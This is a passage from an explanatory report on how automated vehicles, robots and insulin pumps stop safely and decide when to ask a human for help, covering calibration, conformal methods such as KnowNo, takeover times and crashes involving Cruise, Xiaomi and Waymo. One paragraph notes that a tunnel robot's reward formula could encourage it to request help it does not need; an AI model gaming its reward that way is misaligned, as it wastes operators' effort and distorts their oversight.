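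The reason a car stopped affects what can be done next. A car that stopped for heavy rain can set off again when the rain eases, whereas one with a dead power supply needs a tow truck. Many cases fall in between, such as a car that has lost its backup power supply but could still drive a short distance.

A remote worker then has three choices: leave the car where it is, let it drive slowly to a better place, or return it to traffic. Suppose a car with a partial fault has stopped in a motorway lane. If it stays, another vehicle may hit it at high speed. If it moves slowly towards the hard shoulder, the connection may drop halfway, the fault may make it swerve, or it may surprise drivers who expected it to stay still. Kröger and Brettin conclude that the worker may have to choose between two unacceptable options. The worker also relies mostly on data from the car itself, including the sensors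 that may have caused the stop.

The rules give the remote worker little guidance. European Union rules let a fully automated car leave its minimal risk condition only after its own checks, a human operator or both have confirmed that the cause of the stop is gone. They don't specify what to do if the cause remains. In Germany, the remote worker reviews manoeuvres that the car proposes. In Switzerland, if the car can't move itself, only a driver at the scene may move it.

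Kröger and Brettin worked through five of their reasons for a car to stop as trees of yes-or-no questions, in two sessions with at most eight participants. This is a good way to find gaps in a procedure, but it can't show how often a car gets stuck. They expect both remote and on-site help to be essential while automated cars are new.

On-site help has not always arrived quickly. *Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Advances, Putting Autonomous Vehicle Companies on the Hook*, a press release from the senator's office, describes an automated car that became stranded near a grass fire outside Redwood City, California, in August 2025. A highway patrol officer took about 30 minutes to get into the car and move it. Senator Dave Cortese wrote the bill that the release promotes, so he had a reason to choose a striking example, but it does show that police may have to do the company's recovery work. A year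 later, California law still did not require companies to send anyone to the scene, according to *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities* (Conklin, 2026). Conklin lobbied for the same bill on behalf of the state's cities.

The bill has since become law. It allows fines of up to $10,000 when a robotaxi obstructs emergency workers for more than 30 minutes, and requires stronger support from operators from 2028, as IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026) reports. That limit is generous for an obstruction near a fire, and the Redwood City car might have escaped a fine. Another California law gives companies only two minutes to make a car detour or leave after emergency workers send them a digital boundary around a scene, according to FOX 11 Los Angeles' *California's 'robotaxi crackdown'*. A working car can probably comply, but a car that has stopped because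 its steering failed can't.

### Why stopping usually remains the better choice

A defender of the rule can grant all this and still argue that carrying on would usually be worse. When a remote driver loses the connection, nobody is steering or watching the road. Brettin and colleagues therefore reject driving on, even though their simulation is an argument against braking hard. In the Cruise crash, both stops reduced the harm and the movement between them increased it. Stopping in a bad place is also reversible in a way that a collision isn't, because people can tow the car away.

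This reply is convincing when the alternative is to drive blind, but weaker when the device still works in part. A robotaxi with one dead side camera might be able to drive slowly for another 200 metres and stop in a car park, which could be safer for everyone than stopping on a narrow bridge. The rule also looks better on city streets than on motorways, where the traffic around a stopped car moves much faster.

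Designers usually have to choose among several ways of stopping. A car can brake gently or hard, stop now or a little later, and wait for help or try to move to a better place. Three proposals are meant to improve these choices.

### Ranking the fallback states

One proposal is to give the device several fallback states and rank them by how much they restrict it. Kröger and Brettin trace the idea to Gyllenhammar and colleagues, who also argued that judging a stop requires three quantities: how often the device stops, how risky the stopped position is, and how quickly someone resolves it. A ranking for a robotaxi might look like this:

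| Fallback state | What must still work | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Finish the trip at a lower speed | Nearly everything | A second fault on the way |
| Drive to the nearest parking place | Brakes, steering and enough perception for low speeds | A longer drive with a known fault |
| Stop at the kerb or on the shoulder | The same equipment, for a shorter time | Blocking a ramp, cycle lane or fire station |
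| Stop in the lane | Brakes | A collision from behind, or a blocked ambulance |

The car would normally choose the highest row it can still manage safely. If it then loses more equipment, it can move down a row.

The frequency and length of stops matter as much as the ranking. Suppose one fleet stops in traffic lanes ten times a day and clears each car in three minutes, while another stops twice a day but takes 30 minutes each time. The first fleet blocks lanes for 30 minutes a day and the second for 60. If companies reported only the number of stops, the second fleet would look five times better.

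A ranking of fallback options still depends on diagnosing the situation. After the Cruise car hit the pedestrian, stopping in the lane was the safest option on the list, and moving to the kerb was far more dangerous. The order should therefore change after a collision. To do this, the software must detect that a collision has happened, which is easier than working out what kind it was.

### Waiting for a person after a collision

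Koopman argues that after a crash that may have injured someone, an automated car should not move until a human has intervened. At a minimum, he wants the position of every vulnerable person nearby to be clear first, including anyone who might be underneath the car. Any detected collision with a possible person should trigger the wait. A rule limited to frontal crashes would not have kept the Cruise car from driving off, because its software classified the crash as a side impact.

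The European rule on leaving a minimal risk condition might not have prevented the dragging either, because the Cruise car had stopped but had not yet reached that condition, and it moved in order to reach it. A rule that protects people after a crash has to cover the first stop, wherever it happens.

In the Cruise case, waiting would have blocked the road for only a few seconds, but how long a car blocks the road depends on whether anyone answers. During the San Francisco power outage of December 2025, emergency workers trying to contact robotaxi companies reportedly waited up to 53 minutes. Designers therefore have to decide in advance what the car should do if no one replies.

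If someone may be underneath a car, the car should usually stay still, because rescuers can work around it. While freeing the pedestrian in the Cruise crash, rescuers asked the remote workers to keep the car where it was. A car on a railway crossing may need a different rule.

A robot arm that freezes while pressing someone's hand against a table will keep pressing, and waiting for permission to move could make the injury worse. It would be safer for the arm to relax immediately, unless it is also holding something heavy above the person.

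### Operating only where a safe stop is possible

Some unsafe stops are predictable before the trip begins. A car that develops a fault in a tunnel with fast traffic and no shoulder has nowhere safe to stop. Kröger and Brettin suggest excluding such places from the operational design domain, even if the car can normally drive through them.

*Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to remote operation. It describes an automated car that reaches construction works its software can't handle and calls a remote worker, who guides it through. If the connection fails partway, the car is left in a place its software was not designed for, so it makes little sense to rely on that software to find a safe stop.

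Companies often respond to this danger by measuring mobile coverage and operating only where the signal is good. Brettin and colleagues argue that companies can't guarantee the connection because they don't control the masts and networks it depends on. They would allow remote operation only where the vehicle can reach an adequate safe stop without the connection. Losing it would then interrupt the trip but should not create an unreasonable risk.

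Guidance from BSI warns that braking straight ahead would often be risky, so the vehicle would need a separate system that can find a suitable place to stop and steer there. This task is easier than the main driving software's because the system doesn't have to complete the trip. But it has to work in the places where the main software failed, such as a construction site with missing lane markings and workers on foot.

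The proposal would therefore make remote operation less useful, because a company could no longer use a remote driver wherever its software fails. The area its cars can serve might shrink. Brettin and colleagues accept that exceptions may make sense in emergencies, such as when a passenger is in immediate danger. They illustrate the design with a worked example but have not tested it on a vehicle, so it is unclear how many roads would qualify.

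## How a device decides to ask a human

Escalation passes a decision from the device to a human. A device may need this after it has stopped safely, for example to decide whether it can move again, or during normal operation, when it faces a choice it can't make well. An alarm differs from escalation because it signals a condition without necessarily asking for a decision. An insulin pump raises an alarm when it beeps because its battery is low, and escalates when it asks the wearer to confirm an unusually large dose. Escalation also differs from a fallback, in which the device itself chooses a safer mode. In a later review, a person studies a decision that has already taken effect, which may improve the next software version.

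A device can respond to one incident in several ways. A robotaxi that finds its lane blocked may stop, alert the passenger, ask a remote worker whether to cross the centre line, and send its logs to engineers. The stop should usually come first, because the car has to be safe while it waits for an answer.

### What triggers a request

| Trigger | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | A delivery robot asks before every road crossing | It ignores how hard the particular crossing is |
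| Detected fault | A pump with erratic sensor readings asks for a finger-prick test | It covers only faults that the device can detect |
| Leaving the operational design domain | A robotaxi asks for help as fog thickens | Some limits are hard to measure |
| Low confidence | A household robot asks which of two bowls to heat | The confidence may be wrong |
| Request by the user | A passenger presses the help button | The user may be asleep or may not notice the problem |

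Fixed rules are easy to test and explain. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) describes one for a robot that explores tunnels. The robot calls the operator if it moves less than 4 centimetres in 12 seconds, or if the explored area stops growing for 10 seconds. This rule detects a stuck robot but not one that is driving towards a ledge. For AI agents, Nowaczyk recommends limits on the number of steps, the running time and the cost. These limits can catch a language model that keeps retrying a hopeless plan, even if the model is confident in it.

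Some decisions should go to a person even when the device is almost certainly right. A household robot may be able to unlock the front door for a visitor, but the owner should decide who comes in. A confidence trigger can't cover such cases, because the robot can be confident and still lack the authority to decide.

### When asking is worth the cost

Suppose that a device acting alone is wrong with probability p, the human is wrong with probability r, an error costs E, and each request costs A in staff time and delay. Acting alone then costs pE on average, and asking costs rE + A. The device should ask when:

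pE > rE + A

Dividing both sides by E gives:

p > r + A/E

Suppose a robotaxi has to judge whether it can pass a parked van. If the remote worker is wrong 2% of the time, a request costs $5, and an error costs $10,000, then the threshold is 0.02 + 5/10,000, or 0.0205. The first row of the table shows this case, and each of the other rows changes one number.

| Human error rate (r) | Cost of asking (A) | Cost of an error (E) | Ask when p is above |
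|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $5 | $10,000 | 2.05% |
| 2% | $10 | $10,000 | 2.1% |
| 1% | $5 | $10,000 | 1.05% |
| 0% | $5 | $10,000 | 0.05% |
| 2% | $5 | $100 | 7% |

The human's error rate makes up nearly 98% of the threshold in the first row, so halving that rate nearly halves the threshold, while doubling the cost of a request hardly changes it. If a company assumed that its workers never made mistakes, it would set the threshold at 0.05%, and its cars would ask about many situations that they handle better than the workers do. The cost of asking matters more when errors cost less, as in the last row.

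The rule assumes that the human's mistakes do as much harm as the device's and that the answer arrives in time. It also treats A as fixed, although A rises when many devices ask at once. The value of r has to be the human's error rate in the situation at hand. An average over all requests can be misleading, because a worker who sees the same foggy camera image as the car may be wrong far more often than 2% of the time.

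Stopping is often a third option. In the first row, asking costs $205 on average, including the worker's mistakes. If the car could end the trip at the kerb for $150, including vehicle recovery, it should drive on when p is below 1.5% and otherwise stop without asking.

### Why confidence has to be calibrated

The cost rule works only if the device's estimate of p is roughly right. A device is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it succeeds, so that it completes 90% of the tasks for which it reports 90% confidence. If C is the reported confidence and Y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, then for every value c:

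P(Y = 1 | C = c) = c

Overconfidence can keep a device from ever asking a human. Suppose the robotaxi estimates a 0.1% chance of error in a type of situation where it is actually wrong 20% of the time. It never asks, because 0.1% is below the threshold. Over 1,000 such situations, its errors cost $2 million, whereas asking every time would have cost $205,000. The record of requests won't reveal the problem, because the car made none in these situations.

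In *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Zollo and Zemel (2025) measured calibration in four robot models. A vision-language-action model turns camera images and a written instruction directly into motor commands. They measured a model's confidence as the average probability it gave to the movements it chose. They ran 500 simulated trials for each model and set of tasks, sorted the trials by confidence into 12 groups, and compared each group's confidence with its success rate.

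In the models tracked over time, confidence was most informative roughly halfway through a task. Near the end, it was similar in successful and failed runs, because it describes the next movement rather than the whole task. A robot that has just smashed a glass may still be highly confident about where to move its arm.

Zollo and Zemel cut the calibration error by up to about 40% by rewording the instruction in 20 ways and averaging the robot's confidence across the versions. They also illustrated a trigger that stops the robot when its confidence is unusually low for that stage of the task and its gripper is close to an object. In one run, the trigger could have stopped the arm before it knocked over a wine bottle, but in another it would have interrupted a grasp that succeeded.

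Calibration good enough for the robotaxi's threshold of about 2% takes far more than 500 trials. Dividing 500 trials into 12 groups leaves about 42 in each. Even if none of those 42 failed, the group's true failure rate could be about 7% by the 3/n rule, more than three times the threshold.

A calibrated device can also be useless at choosing when to ask. If a robot succeeds at 90% of its tasks and reports 90% confidence on each one, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help predict which tasks it will fail. Under the cost rule, it would ask either every time or never.

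### How KnowNo chooses when to ask

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, introduced KnowNo, an early method that can use a language model's confidence even when it is poorly calibrated. It relies on conformal prediction, the same technique that can turn paired braking tests into a limit on a simulator's error. With a target success rate of 85%, it works roughly as follows:

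1. The researchers collect 400 example situations.
2. For each one, the language model writes four possible next steps. The program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", and the model gives each option a probability.
3. The researchers label the right option and score the example as 1 minus the probability that the model gave it. A high score means that the model thought the right answer unlikely.
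4. They rank the scores from lowest to highest. The threshold q is the 341st score, because 0.85 × 401 rounds up to 341.
5. In a new situation, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − q.
6. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person to choose.

Suppose q is 0.8, so the robot keeps options with a probability of at least 20%. Someone tells it to put the bowl in the microwave, but there is a plastic bowl and a metal one. If the model gives the plastic bowl 55% and the metal bowl 35%, the robot keeps both options and asks which bowl to use. If the model gives the plastic bowl 90%, only that option remains and the robot goes ahead.

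The method works because a new situation from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 401 places in the ranking. The probability that its score is no higher than the 341st is therefore at least 341/401, or just over 85%, and whenever this happens, the set includes the right option. If a model is often confidently wrong, its scores on the examples are high, which raises q, so more options remain and the robot asks more often. Ren and colleagues used a slightly stricter threshold to be 99% sure the guarantee held for the particular examples they had collected. For tasks with several steps, they scored each example by the lowest probability the model gave to a right option at any step.

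Researchers tested KnowNo on two real robots. One sorted toy food according to a person's partly unstated preferences, with a target success rate of 75%. The other handled objects in an office kitchen, with a target of 85%. The "simple" method in the table adds options from most to least probable until their total probability reaches a set level, so it relies on the model's confidence without checking whether it is accurate.

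| Robot and method | Right plan | Task completed | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting, KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| Sorting, simple method | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| Sorting, no help | 41% | 38% | Never |
| Kitchen, KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of trials |
| Kitchen, simple method | 87% | 75% | 81% of trials |
| Kitchen, no help | 62% | 51% | Never |

KnowNo needed less help than the simple method to produce plans of the same quality, but it still asked at least once in 92% of the sorting trials. The researchers deliberately made many of the instructions ambiguous, so an ordinary household robot might ask less. With GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model that tended to choose certain answer letters whatever the question, the plans still met the target, but the robot would have had to ask in 86% of cases.

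Like the limit from the braking tests, the guarantee may not hold in new conditions, such as a different kitchen. It also assumes that the person always answers correctly (r = 0 in the cost rule), that the text given to the model fully describes the scene, and that the robot can carry out the plan. The last assumption failed in the kitchen, where 87% of the plans were right but the robot completed only 76% of the tasks.

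Every failure also counts equally towards the target, whether the device fetches the wrong drink or puts a metal bowl in the microwave. A manufacturer could set a stricter target for dangerous tasks, but would need separate examples of those tasks to calibrate it.

### Detecting a failure during a movement

KnowNo chooses from a short list of written options, but a vision-language-action model produces a stream of small movements, and a failure may develop gradually, for example as the gripper drifts away from a cup. Researchers have therefore built small detectors that run alongside the model and estimate whether the task is going wrong.

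*SAFE* (2025) describes a failure detector that uses the model's internal signals, which look similar in failed runs even when the tasks differ. The detector learns from recorded successes and failures and adds less than a millisecond to each decision. On simulated tasks that were not in its training data, the better of two versions gave a failed run a higher score than a successful one 78% of the time, compared with 74% for the best alternative and 50% for guessing. Averages and maximums of the model's uncertainty about its own output reached 54% to 62%.

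Uncertainty is more useful if the detector examines how it changes within a movement. In *INSIGHT*, Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald (2025) trained a small network on these changes, using a robot arm in a toy kitchen. An expert had labelled whether the robot needed help at each step of the training runs. On familiar tasks, the network caught 78% of the steps that needed help, and 80% of its requests were justified. Conformal thresholds on a single uncertainty figure, set to catch 80% of those steps, caught about 81%, but only about a third of their requests were justified. A guarantee that limits missed requests can therefore still leave a person with many unnecessary ones.

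Labelling every step takes a lot of expert time. Karli and colleagues also trained a version using only labels for whether each run succeeded. It interrupted less, flagging 0.8% of the steps in successful runs instead of 4.7%, but in failed runs its first request for help came at about step 8 instead of step 6. Both versions performed worse when the researchers rearranged the objects or added new ones.

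A request for help may be useless if it comes after the robot has dropped the glass. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, therefore trained a detector called VLA-TuG on the part of each failed run before the failure. They counted a detection only if it came no later than the failure. For types of action absent from training, VLA-TuG caught an average of 39% of failures in time, compared with 30% for a version of SAFE. These figures are averages over false-alarm rates from zero to 40%, so a detector that raised alarms at random would score about 20% at best. On unfamiliar tasks with a real robot, VLA-TuG scored only 26%. A language model watched the videos and labelled when each failure began, so the results also depend on the accuracy of those labels.

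Many earlier detectors guarantee only a limit on false alarms. SAFE and *FailureSpot* (2026) both set their thresholds from successful runs, which can't show how many failures a detector will miss. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) describes a detector that raises an alert if either of two scores crosses its threshold. This should catch more failures than either score alone, but it can also raise more false alarms.

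Podolinsky and colleagues calibrate VLA-TuG for both kinds of error. In four to seven of 14 test runs, depending on the target, their method found no threshold that met both limits, which is useful to know before release. When it did find one, both limits held every time on familiar tasks. On unfamiliar tasks, the limit on false alarms held in 40% to 86% of the runs, compared with at most 21% for the earlier methods. Despite this clear improvement, a manufacturer could not treat the limit as a guarantee for a robot in a new home.

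How many alarms are genuine also depends on how often the robot fails. If a fraction π of runs fail, and the detector flags a fraction β of failures and a fraction α of successes, the share of alarms that are genuine is:

πβ / (πβ + (1 − π)α)

If a detector flags 80% of failures and 20% of successes, then 80% of its alarms are genuine when half of all runs fail, 31% when one run in ten fails, and only 4% when one in a hundred fails. A detector that works well on a research robot that fails often could therefore send the owner of a reliable robot almost nothing but false alarms.

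### Asking a question or asking for a takeover

A robot may need help because the instruction is unclear or because it lacks the skill, and each problem calls for a different request. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) extends KnowNo to tell the two apart. The robot generates ten possible movements and predicts the outcome of each. One language model describes the outcomes in words, and another compares them with the instruction, with "none of the above" as an extra option. The robot then uses conformal prediction to choose which options to keep.

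If only one movement remains, the robot carries it out. If several options remain, it asks a question, such as whether the block goes in the left or the right hole. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to take over and guide the arm by remote control. The robot later learns from these corrections.

The language model's overconfidence was a problem here too. Suppose the user asks the robot to put a block in the hole on the side of their dominant hand, and all ten movements put it in the right-hand hole. The model tends to approve them and ignore the possibility that the user is left-handed. Yuan and colleagues reduced this overconfidence by having the model first list what the user might mean and how likely each meaning is.

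With the new method, people had to intervene in 6% of the real robot's steps as it placed cups in bins. They intervened in 10% of steps when they watched the robot and stepped in whenever they saw fit, and in 16% when the robot asked for help because several copies of its control program disagreed. The comparison somewhat favors the new method, because it counts each question as one step of intervention, and answering a question probably takes a person longer than one step.

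### Learning where people do better

People are better at some decisions than others. A remote worker may easily understand a police officer's gesture but struggle to judge the width of a gap from a screen. Learning to defer trains a device to hand over the cases a human is likely to handle better. *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) notes that human feedback may be wrong or costly, which is a reason not to hand over every case.

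In the setup that *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) describes, a program can either answer or pass the case to one of several experts, who may be people or other AI models. During training, a wrong answer from the program costs 1 and a right one costs 0. Passing the case to an expert has its own cost, which can depend on the situation x. In a simple version, that cost is 1 if the expert is wrong and 0 otherwise. If each request also carries a fee of A/E, the cheapest policy is the cost rule with error rates for the particular situation:

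p(x) > r(x) + A/E

This cost is hard to minimise directly in training because it jumps between values instead of changing smoothly. Researchers therefore use a smooth substitute and try to prove that minimising it also minimises the original cost. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) derives a family of such substitutes for systems that can defer to several experts. These would suit a household robot that can ask either its owner or the manufacturer's staff, who know different things and cost different amounts to consult.

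The method also needs data on how people perform in the situations the device handles alone. A robotaxi company normally has its workers' answers only for cases its cars escalated. It would also have to show workers a sample of the other cases for the system to learn where the workers would have done better than the car.

Jiang and colleagues trained their tunnel robot on the results of past help instead. The robot learned from 134 simulated missions to predict how much progress it would make alone and how much after a person suggested a route. It also learned when asking led to the best results over time. In simulation and in a study with a physical robot, it made more progress per request than a robot using the fixed rule, and its operators had less work. It gave novices better support without making experts perform worse.

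However, its reward formula can encourage the robot to ask for help it doesn't need, because the robot earns 1 point for making progress alone but between 6 and 11 for making progress after help. Jiang and colleagues report fewer unnecessary requests, which suggests that this was not the main effect in practice. The formula also rewards explored area and doesn't measure harm. A robotaxi company would have to use the harm from errors and the burden of requests instead, and its driving logs may contain too few serious errors for the car to learn from them directly.

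## Whether the human can give a good answer in time

Even when a device requests help at the right moment, the person can still answer late or wrongly. They need time to respond, a clear view of the situation and some practice at that kind of decision. Their role largely determines how much of each they have.

### Who has the final say

| Role | Who has the final say | Time available |
|---|---|---|
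| Takeover by a person present | The person, once they take control | Seconds in a car, minutes or hours with an insulin pump |
| Remote assistance | The device, which can reject the advice | Seconds or minutes, if the device can wait safely |
| Remote driving | The remote driver, within limits the device enforces | A fraction of a second for each correction |
| Later review | The manufacturer, when it changes the next version | Days or weeks, but too late for the original event |

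In practice, the boundaries are less clear. In February 2026, US senator Edward Markey questioned seven companies that run automated vehicles about their remote workers, and his office published their replies. According to *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), remote workers at the driverless truck company Aurora can only advise, and a truck follows the advice only if it finds a safe way to do so. May Mobility's workers have a little more power. According to the company's letter, they can approve a manoeuvre outside the vehicle's pre-approved behaviour, but the vehicle can still reject or delay it.

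As a last resort, Tesla lets a worker take control of a robotaxi that is stationary or barely moving and drive it remotely at up to 10 mph. Waymo told Markey that it doesn't use remote drivers, but it has a tool that lets a specialist prompt a stopped car to move onto the shoulder at 2 mph with a fixed steering angle. That is close to remote driving, though Waymo had used it only in training.

Later review can reduce how often a device needs help. Motional, another robotaxi company, trains its software on plans that its workers have reviewed. Unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by 2026. Motional didn't publish the totals, so part of that fall could reflect growth in other kinds of request.

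### Bainbridge's argument

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the basic problem with takeover in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She wrote about industrial plants and aircraft, but her reasoning applies to any machine that hands control back to a person. Designers automate the tasks they can and leave the rest to the operator. Without the routine work, the operator's manual skills fade, so they are out of practice when the machine hands over control. Something has usually gone wrong by then, so the operator needs more skill than routine operation required. They also have to work out what the machine has been doing.

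Better automation can make each handover more likely to go badly. Suppose a car asks its driver to take over once a week. If engineers make the software ten times as reliable, the driver gets only about five chances a year to practise, and the remaining cases are probably harder. Total harm may still fall because there are far fewer handovers.

People can't reliably make up for a lack of practice by watching closely. Bainbridge cited laboratory evidence that even motivated people can't watch effectively for rare events for more than about half an hour. Htin gives two fatal examples in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*. In 2021, the pilots of Sriwijaya Air Flight 182 failed to check their engine instruments for several minutes after an automatic throttle malfunctioned, and they couldn't recover when the autopilot disengaged. In 2018, the safety driver of an Uber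 test car was streaming a television show when the car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Both crashes fit the laboratory evidence, though two cases can't establish how often people fail at this task.

Bainbridge recommended regular manual practice and simulator training, but pointed out that nobody can simulate a fault they haven't thought of. A remote worker who answers requests from a whole fleet gets plenty of practice, but joins each situation without having seen what led up to it.

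### How long a takeover takes

Researchers usually measure takeover time from the car's request to the driver's first action on the wheel or pedals. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies and found an average of about 2.7 seconds. The averages in individual experiments ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. Drivers responded faster in urgent situations and more slowly when they were holding a device or looking away from the road.

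Drivers often take longer if nothing forces them to hurry. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers in a simulator to resume control when there was no emergency. The median time was about 4.5 seconds for drivers with nothing else to do and 6 seconds for those reading, but individual times ranged from 2 to 26 seconds. A system that allows only enough time for the average driver will give many others too little.

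Drivers may take hold of the wheel before they can drive well again. In *Transition to manual* (2014), Merat, Jamson and colleagues found that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again after automated driving.

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car on motorways and similar roads while the driver does something else. The text that MarkLines reproduces requires the system to manage every situation, including failures, and lets the driver override it at any time. When the system needs the driver back, it issues a takeover request (a "transition demand" in the regulation) and must immediately suspend films and other distractions on the car's own screens. If the driver doesn't respond, the car begins to stop, but it must wait at least ten seconds after the request unless there is an exceptional reason, such as a severe failure.

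The car must therefore normally wait at least ten seconds for the driver, and it must keep driving safely throughout. At 130 km/h, the highest speed the regulation allows, it travels about 360 metres in that time. Some drivers may not be ready by then. A driver who needs 26 seconds would respond too late, but the car would already be stopping.

The rule may not cover all future cars. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 5 to the 01 series of amendments* (2026) describes a plan to exclude lane keeping systems that regulators have approved under a newer UN regulation on automated driving. The rule also doesn't cover ordinary driver assistance, which steers and brakes while the driver watches the road. The separate UN rules for those systems, published on EUR-Lex, keep the driver responsible throughout.

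### The Xiaomi crash

A driver-assistance system may warn the driver only moments before a crash. On the night of 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 electric car was travelling on a motorway near Tongling, in eastern China, with its Navigate on Autopilot feature switched on. Roadworks had diverted traffic into the opposite carriageway, with barriers in place, as Zhu, in *Xiaomi SU7 electric vehicle crash in Anhui leaves 3 dead*, reports. The car hit a concrete barrier and caught fire, killing all three people on board. Gizmochina's *Fatal Xiaomi SU7 crash kills three* (2025) sets out the data that Xiaomi released:

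| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 22:27:17 | The driver is using the system at 116 km/h |
| 22:44:24 | The car detects an obstacle, warns the driver and starts to slow |
| 22:44:25 | The driver takes control, steers left and brakes at 31% |
| 22:44:26 | She steers slightly right and brakes at 38% |
| 22:44:26–28 | The car hits the barrier at 97 km/h |

Reports differ on the time between warning and impact. TechNode's *Five key facts about a dramatic Xiaomi EV crash that kills three* (2025) puts it at no more than three seconds. KrASIA's *Three dead in SU7 crash* says the driver took over within a second and the crash came three seconds later, for a total of up to four. Subtracting the times in the log gives two to four seconds, but the log records only whole seconds, so the true interval could be from just over one second to just under five.

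The driver took control about a second after the warning, faster than the 2.3-second average that TechNode cites from the American road safety regulator. In two to four seconds, the car would have covered roughly 60 to 120 metres. Braking at 7 m/s² from 116 km/h takes about 74 metres, or 106 metres if the driver needs one second to react. Even an ideal response would have prevented the crash only if the warning came close to four seconds before impact.

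Harder braking could still have made the impact less severe. The car slowed by only 19 km/h, which full braking would have achieved in under a second. But the driver had almost no time to work out what was ahead, and a person who has just taken over may reasonably try to steer around an obstacle instead of braking hard.

The driver also seems to have paid too little attention beforehand. Fortune's *Xiaomi shares fall reports deadly SU7 EV accident* (2025) reports that the car had issued alerts because she apparently wasn't holding the wheel. Chinese law required her to stay attentive, so the authorities could hold her liable. However, the car's automatic emergency braking did not respond to barriers or traffic cones, so she was the only backup for these common roadwork obstacles.

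Chinese government guidelines recommend at least ten seconds between a warning and the driver's return to control, according to TechNode. At 116 km/h, a car would have to detect the barrier from about 320 metres away to give that much notice. Alternatively, the car could slow down or ask the driver to take over at the first sign of roadworks.

### Alarms that people sleep through

A person wearing an insulin pump usually has more time to respond than a driver, but may be asleep. Buckingham, Block and colleagues (2005), in *Response to Nocturnal Alarms Using a Real-Time Glucose Sensor*, filmed children and teenagers sleeping with an early glucose monitor. The young people woke to 29% of individual alarms and to 66% of alarm episodes, which could include several alarms in a row.

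If each alarm had an independent 29% chance of waking someone, three alarms would wake them 64% of the time. Repeating an alarm helps, but each repeat takes time, and in this study a third of the episodes still woke nobody. Assuming independence also overstates the benefit of repeating, because a child who sleeps through one alarm is probably sleeping deeply enough to miss the next.

Frequent alarms can also lead people to ignore them (alarm fatigue) or to stop using the automation. *Real-World Hybrid Closed-Loop Discontinuation* (Messer et al., 2020) followed 92 young people using an early automated insulin system, the MiniMed 670G. Within six months, about 30% had stopped using its automated mode. Common complaints included the number of alarms, difficult sensor calibrations and the time the system required. The study can't isolate the effect of the alarms, and newer sensors need less calibration,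 but it shows that a demanding safeguard can lead people to stop using the automation.

Suppose a pump wakes its wearer twice a week, and one alarm in 50 needs urgent action. The wearer gets up about 100 times a year for two real emergencies. A manufacturer could reserve its loudest alarm for dangerous cases and alert a parent or partner if the wearer doesn't respond.

### A wrong answer in Austin

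Remote assistance can go wrong even when the device recognises that it needs help and stops to ask, as a Waymo robotaxi did in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is still investigating, and its *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account.

At about 7:55 a.m., a westbound school bus stopped in the right lane of East Oltorf Street to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and it had extended both stop arms, the folding stop signs on the driver's side. The road had two through-lanes in each direction, an eastbound turning lane and no central divider, so Texas law required traffic in both directions to stop. It was daylight, the weather was clear and the road was dry.

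The empty robotaxi was travelling east in the left through-lane and was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the westbound lane beside it. The robotaxi sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed in the eastbound lane to its right. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the robotaxi drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. A car behind it followed.

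Six vehicles passed the bus, five of them with human drivers, and nobody was hurt. People make this mistake too, though that doesn't excuse the robotaxi. Its mistake was also part of a wider pattern. *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Coglianese, 2026) reports that most of the school bus violations regulators are reviewing came after Waymo said it had fixed the software.

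The prompt combined the questions of whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were on, so "No" could mean that it was another kind of bus, that the signals were off, or that the agent couldn't see any signals. The NTSB doesn't report whether the agent had an option such as "can't tell". The prompt also left out what the car would do with the answer. An agent who knew that "No" would send the car past a bus carrying children might have looked for longer.

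A safer design would separate the two questions and treat "can't tell" as a reason to wait, because a wrong "no" could kill a child, while a wrong "yes" only delays an empty car until the bus leaves.

The NTSB has not published what the agent could see. An out-of-date picture is an unlikely explanation for the agent's error, because the bus was already displaying its signals before the car sent its question, and its stop arms were still out when the car passed. A still image could have caught the flashing lights while they were dark, but the stop arms should have been visible. Glare, low image quality, a passing vehicle or inattention could explain the error. The agent may also have seen other cars driving past and assumed that the signals were off.

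**Why the car accepted the answer.** Waymo told Markey that its cars can reject advice and refuse unsafe paths. It cited a video in which a car delays a suggested route because a cyclist is about to cross it. A car can make that check by comparing the route with what its sensors detect. In Austin, however, the agent supplied a fact the car could not determine on its own. Once the car treated the signals as inactive, an empty lane past the bus would have looked safe.

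The car could have weighed the answer against its own evidence. Suppose that before asking, it puts the probability of active signals at a, and that the agent's answer is wrong with probability r. After the agent answers "No", the probability that the signals are active is:

ar / (ar + (1 − a)(1 − r))

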